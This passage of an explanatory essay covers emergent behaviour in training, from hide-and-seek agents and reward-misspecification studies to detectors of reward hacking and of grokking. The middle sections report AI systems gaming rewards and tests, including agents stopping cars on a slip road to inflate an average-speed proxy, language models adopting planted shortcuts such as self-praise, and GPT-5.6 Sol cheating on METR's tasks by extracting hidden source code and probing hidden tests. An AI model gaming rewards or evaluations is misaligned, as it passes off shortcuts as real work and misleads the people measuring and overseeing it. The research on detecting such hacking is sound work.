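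In one variant of the game, the seekers earned reward by collecting food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This does protect the food, so it is debatable whether to call it reward hacking. Box surfing is a clearer case of agents exploiting a flaw in the simulator, although the seekers were still finding the hiders, as the reward was meant to encourage.

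### Why the reward could stay level

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss. Leaving aside the penalty for going out of bounds, if the hiders stay hidden for a share h of the scored time, the average rewards per time step are

hiders: h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1

seekers: 1 − 2h

The hiders' and seekers' rewards always add up to zero. Suppose that early in training the hiders stay out of sight half the time by running behind walls. Much later, they build forts and lock away the ramps, but they still stay out of sight only half the time because the seekers have learned to surf on boxes. Each team's average reward is 0 in both cases, although both teams now play completely differently.

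The reward can also reverse direction. In a version of the game where hiders could eat food only while hidden, the amount they ate fell as the seekers learned to chase and rose when the hiders learned to build forts. It levelled off when the seekers started using ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. A team can learn something useful while its reward falls. In the main game, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered how to stop box surfing. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box.

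Baker and colleagues point out that a rating like AlphaZero's Elo can show that agents are improving, but not whether they have found a new strategy or got better at an old one.

They therefore measured how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and counted how many they locked. These measurements tracked the strategies fairly well. When hiders began building forts, the number of boxes they moved and locked during the preparation phase jumped. But box surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement during the main phase, which an observer who hadn't watched any games could easily have ignored. The measurements also leave out direction, so dragging a ramp to the fort and dragging it away look alike.

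### What the transfer tests added

The team also designed five tests, with the same kinds of objects, to measure what the agents could do outside the game. They gave the agents' trained networks further training on each test. They then compared them with networks that started from random weights and with networks that had learned by exploring, earning reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in.

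- **Object counting:** watch six boxes slide behind a wall and predict how many went each way.
- **Lock and return:** find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point.
- **Sequential lock:** lock four boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
- **Construction from blueprint:** put boxes on marked spots.
- **Shelter construction:** build a shelter around a cylinder.

The researchers tested object counting with a kind of probe. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its memory.

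The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both alternatives on lock and return, sequential lock, and construction from blueprint, but slightly worse than the exploring agents at object counting. Although they had built forts in millions of games, they learned shelter construction a little more slowly than the networks that started from scratch, and reached the same final performance. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were tied to the details of hide-and-seek, so further training couldn't easily reuse them.

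The researchers then ran the tests on networks saved during each of the six strategies. Performance on lock and return improved with every strategy, and the last network did 20% better than the first. So the agents' memory seems to have improved throughout training, which the reward alone could not have shown. The agents were very good at object counting while they were still just running and chasing, but then lost the ability. On the two building tests, the network that had never built a fort did about as well as the later ones.

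The differences were modest and most of the tests used only three runs, so the details may not replicate. But the tests detected gains and losses that the game's score didn't show. They also showed that a dramatic change in behaviour, like the start of fort building, can happen without the agents gaining a general skill.

### Larger networks and sudden drops

The hide-and-seek reward was a fair description of the game, but designers often have to reward a substitute, or *proxy*. Sony's designers, for example, rewarded Ace for good returns instead of wins. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when the proxy is slightly wrong. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and then scored them by the "true" reward, which the designers were supposed to care about.

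The nine proxies belonged to four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The main experiment varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

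One of the four drops occurred on a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

The arithmetic is easy to see in an invented example. If 21 cars all travel at 25 metres a second, the average speed is 25. If one car stands still and the other 20 speed up to 30, the average becomes

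(20 × 30 + 1 × 0) ÷ 21 ≈ 28.6

The proxy has improved by 14%, while the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

In the COVID task, the proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, before many patients were in intensive care. This kept both illness and the average level of restrictions low, but a real government might struggle to justify rules against a threat that people couldn't yet see. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much politics matters to the person judging it. Similarly, in the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, which is a failure only if the patient cares more about cost than about medical risk.

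These sudden drops in true reward appeared between finished networks of different sizes, not between checkpoints of one run. Developers who test a small model therefore cannot safely assume that a larger one will behave the same way. Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training in Riverraid, where the proxy reward gave too little weight to flying smoothly. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training lowered the true reward.

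Checking in advance that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward does not reliably prevent reward hacking. In most of the cases, the two were positively correlated both early in training and at the end, and reward hacking still happened. A correlation describes only the behaviour an agent already shows, and further training can lead the agent to behaviour for which the correlation does not hold.

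### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If the true reward is rarely available, developers need another way to notice the drop. Pan and colleagues proposed a test for this called Polynomaly. A detector is given one *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must identify the problematic policies in a set of others. The set contained 74 policies from five traffic and COVID tasks, and 38 of the policies were problematic. One of the researchers labeled the policies using their true rewards and left out the ambiguous cases.

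Their detectors run the unknown policy and compare its choices with those the trusted policy would make in the same situations. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance. For a choice among a few actions, it is

½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose the trusted policy keeps the current COVID rules with 80% probability and tightens or loosens them with 10% each, while the unknown policy tightens them with 80% and does the other two with 10% each. The distance is about 0.33. The detector calculates such distances throughout a rollout and takes either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

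The results below are AUROC scores, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and error in the proxy | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road monitored | 74.6% | 57.1% |
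| Merging traffic, speed instead of journey time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck traffic, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Both detectors, and a third based on another measure of distance, scored below 60% on at least one task. For each task, at least one detector scored above 70%, but a developer wouldn't know which one to use without already knowing what was wrong with the reward. A more basic difficulty is that a large distance shows only that a policy differs from the trusted one, and a much better policy would differ too.

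### DeepSeek's learned reward

Developers face an even harder problem with language models, which are networks that produce text, because there is no formula for a helpful answer. They often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The language model then learns by RL to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

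When DeepSeek trained a language model using scores from a reward model, the reward trended upward while the language model's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. To an engineer who watched only the reward, the language model would have seemed to be improving quickly. The reward could rise either because the answers were better or because they suited the reward model's mistakes. The engineers could tell that something was wrong only because they had a second test that wasn't part of the reward.

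DeepSeek plausibly calls this reward hacking, but the evidence is a bit weaker than it looks. The pairs used to train the reward model contained no reasoning questions, and a model that got better at writing letters, for example, might also lose some of its programming skill. To be sure that the reward was being hacked, one would want people to compare the helpfulness of answers from early and late in the run.

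DeepSeek responded by limiting its use of learned rewards. For mathematics and programming tasks, including those used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it used fixed rules that check the answer or run the code. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used the preference reward only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Dating the onset

DeepSeek's example has no marked point where the hacking began, and it would be hard to add one, since nobody knows the true quality of every answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the flaw themselves. They used a language model as a judge to score each answer against a list of criteria, and a second judge to look for one particular shortcut. The reward was

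reward = quality score + 0.5 × (1 if the shortcut is present, otherwise 0)

An answer that uses the shortcut and has a quality score of 0.4 beats an answer without it that scores 0.8. The shortcuts were certain words, a certain format, and phrases of blessing and self-praise. The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when reward and quality diverged. They put the onset at the first training step where the gap between reward and quality was large and the shortcut was common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 versions of the thresholds for "large" and "common" and used the most frequent result.

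The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking developed in six of the eight combinations of task and shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
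| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the shortcut was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If a fifth of the good answers and a third of the bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 0.5. Shortcuts with a low ratio took longer to become common. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut often appears in good answers, training reinforces both, so the shortcut is already common when the bonus starts to matter. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the pattern is useful if it holds, because developers could calculate the ratio for a suspected shortcut early in a run.

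After the onset, most of the shortcuts spread quickly, increasing by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format shortcut was the exception. The model was also least reliable at producing it on request, succeeding 66% of the time compared with 95% or more for the others. Learning a shortcut could also make the model's answers much worse. On a test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw. After learning to praise itself, it scored only 36.1, even though its reward had kept climbing.

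The last column of the table comes from a detector built by Wang and colleagues, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It received the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the separate quality scores. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a guess about the shortcut and then narrowed down when the shortcut had spread. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the format shortcut, which spread so gradually that its onset is vague. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases completely.

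This is a good result for working out afterwards when a hack began. But the detector has to compare early answers with late ones, in which the shortcut is obvious, and an engineer who wants to stop a run at step 70 doesn't have the answers from step 400 yet.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signals of reward hacking often appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its output. These signals come earlier in the same answer, not earlier in training. The experiments covered one benchmark and a few kinds of model.

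### Predicting the onset before training

Another option is to forecast the hacking before the run begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems that had a known loophole. In one version of the loophole, the model could write its own tests and pass those; in the other, it could see a few example tests and write code that worked only for them. One such program, for a problem about colouring grids, returned the right answers for three particular grids and 0 for almost everything else.

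Deng and colleagues defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Wang and colleagues defined it differently, so the step numbers of the two studies aren't comparable.

Some models that hacked more before training took much longer to reach the onset than models that hacked less, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The onset also depended heavily on the settings. More rollouts per problem could bring it forward, which fits the pass@k formula. If a hack turns up once in 1,000 attempts, 16 rollouts of a problem include it about 1.6% of the time and 64 rollouts about 6.2%, and RL can reinforce the hack only after it has turned up. Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking begin sooner, perhaps because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

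SimHack is a simulator that ignores the network's weights. For each problem, it stores three probabilities: that the model solves it, that the model hacks it and that the model does neither. It then repeats two operations. It draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities, and it updates the probabilities according to what it drew. In simplified form, the update is

new tendency ∝ α × old tendency + β

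where α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a problem, and β carries over effects from other problems. The researchers estimated both from a few real runs.

Researchers fitted the simulator SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion, under eight training set-ups it had not been fitted to. Its predictions of the typical onset were off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because real runs vary so much. The researchers then used SimHack to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones.

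An abrupt change in a training run can be partly predictable even when its exact timing is random. But forecasting it requires earlier runs on the same problems, with the hacks labelled. Deng and colleagues could label the hacks because they knew the loopholes and had a full set of tests for each problem. Nobody could have fitted such a simulator to box surfing before a seeker first did it.

### One model, three time horizons

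Models can also exploit a test after training, which makes measurements of what they have learned unreliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time, not how long the model can keep running.

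In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

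The time horizon depends enormously on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The figures for GPT-5.6 range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, even though they come from the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

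None of the three rules for scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Counting them as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a task it didn't solve. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

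## Grokking: sudden generalisation after a long plateau

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents learned by trial and error, but in *supervised learning* a network learns from a fixed set of examples with the right answers. Engineers keep some examples back as a test, because a network can memorise all its training examples and still fail on new ones. Once a network has memorised its training data, more training usually helps little. In grokking, however, the network gets every training example right early on, does badly on the test for a long time, and then gets nearly all of it right.

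Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. The networks received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so they could learn about the numbers only from the equations.

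In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to 1,000,000 to get almost all of those right. Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps might have concluded that the network could only memorise.

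The word "sudden" is slightly misleading for this run. The climb in test accuracy lasted for most of the training, and it looks steep in the published graph because the time axis is logarithmic. Power and colleagues also chose settings that emphasised how late generalisation can begin. This run is remarkable for its delay, and later experiments produced sharper climbs.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of all the equations, removing one percentage point increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. On one of the more complicated operations, the network never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations. During the plateau, accuracy doesn't show whether a network will eventually generalise.

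### How a network adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network generalised after around 10,000 training steps, each of which was an *epoch*, or complete pass through the training pairs.

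It had learned to treat numbers as rotations. On a clock with only seven hours, 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends at the same place as two sevenths, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. The network does this in four steps:

1. It converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the *frequency*, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
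2. It combines the coordinates of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the score at frequency 1 is cos(2π(9 − c)/7). The table also includes frequency 2, which doubles every angle.

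| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, but with two it scores 1.60 higher, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score poorly at the other. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost equal to the right answer's. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

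### The evidence for the circuit

A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for this circuit.

Activity throughout the network repeated at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Breaking down the weights that represent the inputs into waves revealed only six significant frequencies, five of which were used by later parts of the network.

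One set of weights turns the network's internal activity into scores for the answers. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The activity that those patterns pick out closely matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the identities require. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula with just one frequency.

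These findings show that the network contains the parts needed for this calculation, but it could still be getting its answers in some other way. The team therefore removed parts of the calculation and measured the *loss*, which here is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73, and a perfect one has a loss of 0. When they removed the ten patterns from the activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the final scores, the already tiny test loss fell by 70%. The network therefore uses this circuit to get its answers, and what remains outside the circuit slightly interferes.

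This is much stronger evidence than the probes provided for AlphaZero, but it took a lot of manual work on a one-layer network trained on one simple task.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was present at each point. They defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the network's scores keep only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circular method gets better at giving the right answer.
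- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when the scores keep everything *except* those frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorisation, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method.

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
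| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing one method with another while its training and test losses hardly moved. The sudden generalisation came after the circuit had formed, while the network was removing what it had memorised.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that a network with a working method can keep failing the test because the memorised solution adds noise that drowns out the general one. Suppose that on an unseen sum the circuit puts the right answer 3 points ahead of a certain wrong one, but leftover memorisation puts the wrong answer 5 points ahead, so the network gets the sum wrong. If the circuit's lead grows to 4 and the noise shrinks to 3, the network gets it right. Both changes are modest, but if the same thing happens to thousands of sums at around the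 same time, accuracy rises sharply.

### Why the network switches methods

Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The circular method works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay keeps pushing the network towards it. Their networks took much longer to grok with less weight decay, and didn't grok at all without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions.

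An experiment in Golwala's *ILDR* (2026) also supports a causal role for weight decay. Cutting weight decay to a tenth partway through training raised the average time to grok from about 5,600 steps to 16,300. But the famous run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, though it lasted 25 times as many steps as Nanda's. They also found that random noise in training can help a network generalise. So weight decay can greatly speed up grokking, but it is not the only possible cause.

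*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives a reason why weight decay favours one method over the other. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces confident answers with small weights. Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example must be stored, while the efficiency of a general rule stays about the same. Suppose memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the rule needs 1,500 units in total. Memorisation is then more efficient for 1,000 examples, but the rule is more efficient for 3,000.

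This theory implies, surprisingly, that a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, because memorisation then becomes more efficient. The researchers observed this "ungrokking" on many tasks, and test accuracy sometimes fell to nearly zero. The theory is less precise about how little data is needed to cause it. Some networks trained from scratch on around 2,000 examples settled at about 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000. The researchers suggest this difference arises because training from scratch can first produce a less efficient version of the general circuit.

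*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) focuses on the overall size of a network's weights. A network with large weights can easily fit its training data, but it does well on test data only if the weights are neither too large nor too small. A network that starts with overly large weights therefore memorises quickly and generalises only once they have shrunk. Liu and colleagues used this idea to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

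Another explanation is that the network moves from *lazy* to *feature* learning. In lazy learning, a network mostly keeps its initial representations of the inputs and only adjusts how it combines them. This can be enough to fit the training data, but the network generalises later, when it learns new representations, such as positions on a circle. On this account, grokking doesn't require weight decay, which fits the famous run.

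These explanations overlap a lot. Moving numbers onto a circle, for example, changes the representation and also gives the network a more efficient circuit. But none of them can cover every case. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no internal representations to learn. They also produced grokking by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. For modular addition, circuit efficiency seems the most convincing explanation, since it predicted something that nobody had been looking for.

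### Grokking outside small tasks

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking has little direct relevance to practical AI. It mostly appears on small artificial datasets and weakens as the data grows. They note that researchers who produced it on other kinds of data did so by starting training with much larger weights than usual. They also cite work suggesting that the jump often looks dramatic because people plot accuracy, and looks less so when they plot the loss.

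The complaint about loss is only partly right for the best-known examples. In Power's division run, the test loss rose during the plateau, from about step 100 to step 100,000, as if the network were getting worse. In Nanda's run, the test loss was flat during circuit formation and then dropped suddenly. A scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but in these runs even a smooth measure of test performance would have given an observer no useful warning.

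Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking is still worth studying as a way to test broad theories of how networks learn, and they give progress measures as an example. This seems a good defence of Nanda's work, which would be useful even if no large model ever grokked.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that large models grok. They studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints. In *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Because the model sees most of this text only once, it can't memorise by repetition as Power's networks did.

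Li and colleagues therefore changed the definition. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they gave each checkpoint a little extra training so that it could follow instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions about mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of related text, and the delay was longer for mathematics and programming. Different groups of data went through the process at different times, so there was no single moment when the whole model grokked.

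The study by Li and colleagues gives decent evidence that abilities keep improving after the loss on related text has levelled off, but weak evidence of abrupt transitions like those in small networks. A model can have a low loss on text it hasn't seen yet, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so a graph of any one group will show a rise around that checkpoint almost automatically. They used only ten checkpoints, so a rise that looks sudden could have taken about a tenth of the run.

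### Can anyone see it coming?

Nanda and colleagues said that their measures explained grokking but couldn't predict when it would happen. Several researchers have since built detectors to predict its timing.

Golwala's detector, ILDR, measures how neatly a network sorts its inputs. In addition modulo 97, all the sums that equal 12 form one class, all those that equal 13 form another, and so on. ILDR takes the network's internal activity on test examples and calculates

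ILDR = average squared distance between the centres of the classes ÷ average squared distance of the examples from their own centre

The ratio is high when the examples of each class are bunched together and the classes are far apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, it went off an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250. The networks grokked after 4,200 to 5,900 steps, so this is a fair amount of warning. On a harder task with permutations, the alarm went off 14,800 steps before grokking.

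The warning disappeared when the network trained on 40% or 50% of the data instead of 30%. Golwala attributes this to the network reorganising and generalising at almost the same time when it has plenty of data. But those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the detector only takes its baseline at step 3,000, so it could not have given much warning. An engineer who doesn't know roughly when grokking will happen wouldn't know when to take the baseline.

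The alarm is also a poor guide to how soon the jump will come. In five other runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. Golwala doesn't report how often the alarm goes off in networks that never grok, a rate that is essential for judging a detector.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do report false alarms. Their detector follows the probabilities that a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. It fits a simple model of how these change over time and raises an alarm when the model suddenly fits badly. They tested it on five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't:

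| The misfit must exceed its baseline by | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The 1,068 steps are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 142 to 2,426. On runs with another set of random starting weights, the same rule (10 times, twice in a row) raised almost no alarms and caught nothing. The false alarms would also matter more if grokking were rare. Suppose one run in 100 groks, and the detector catches 80% of those but also goes off in half of the others. Then the share of alarms that are correct is

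(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6%

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal that needs no test examples. The procedure trains the network on two small batches of training data, A then B, returns to the starting weights, trains on B then A, and compares the resulting weights. A large difference means the network is in a region where small changes to its weights interact strongly. The signal rose before grokking in all 11 runs of a command-translation task in which it could be detected, and in all 15 grokking runs of a nested-bracket task. These counts cover only networks that grokked, so they don't measure false alarms.

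Xu also found that slower runs had proportionally longer warnings. For the command task, the fitted rule is

warning = 0.149 × (time to grok)^1.18

The rule can't hold for long runs. Xu's slowest run on that task grokked after about 115,000 steps, but the rule would put the warning roughly 140,000 steps earlier, before training began. In the slowest runs, the actual lead time was 90–97% of the time to grok. From a warning that early, an engineer can learn that something may happen, but not whether to expect it tomorrow or next month.

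*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports the most thorough test of such detectors, using 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On digits, a detector that combined several signals gave warning a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the delay. But it stopped working when Howe changed the training method in a way that controlled the size of the weights, because this disrupted the signals the detector used to keep false alarms low. A simple probe still worked after the change but was easier to fool.

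Howe's modular arithmetic experiments included networks that had developed the right internal structure but couldn't generalise. No detector could give useful warnings in these experiments while keeping false alarms to 5%, because the networks that couldn't generalise showed more signs of progress than the ones that were about to grok.

### Measures for known and unknown tasks

Restricted loss gives a much clearer picture than any of these detectors, but nobody could have calculated it during Nanda's run because it requires the five key frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other transformers use between three and eight frequencies for the same task, and that different training settings can lead to different circuits. So even an engineer who expects a circular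 method doesn't know exactly which version to measure.

A small change of task can also break the measure. Networks that learn to *multiply* modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messy and quite different method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that this was a result of analysing them with a tool meant for addition. The networks had turned multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 go through every number except 0:

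3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the network looks as simple as Nanda's. Someone who had tracked the frequencies during training with the numbers in their usual order could have missed a simple circuit as it formed.

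*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tried less specific measures of how regular the waves in a network are. One tracked grokking well for addition and another for multiplication, so choosing between them still required knowing the task. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of circular method in an image-generating network that learned to add from pictures of numbers. A measure designed for one type of network may therefore work on another if the task is the same.

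When researchers know part of the mechanism beforehand, they can forecast surprisingly well. Howe showed this with *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". To form one, the model first needs a part that links each word to the word before it. Howe trained 30 small models with the same settings but different random starting weights, and measured when this earlier part appeared. It came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the model could copy repeated text. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

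Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new models with different settings or a different artificial language. The rule predicted a 300-step window for each model and was right for 19 out of 20. But in a language where linking neighbouring words was useful for another reason, it raised a false alarm in all ten models that had no way to learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's output. Changing the speed of learning or the batch size could also more than double the 975-step gap. A proportional rule handled these changes better. Under this rule, if the earlier part appears at step 5,000, copying should appear at around step 5,950 (1.19 × 5,000).

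For an unknown task, engineers have only general signals, such as Xu's or one that Li and colleagues developed for language models like OLMoE, which send each word through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Li and colleagues compared the routes that different training texts took. After the loss had levelled off, the routes became more alike, and this correlated strongly with benchmark scores. The measure takes little compute and doesn't depend on a particular task. But with ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate, and engineers can't tell from a change in the routes which ability is developing.

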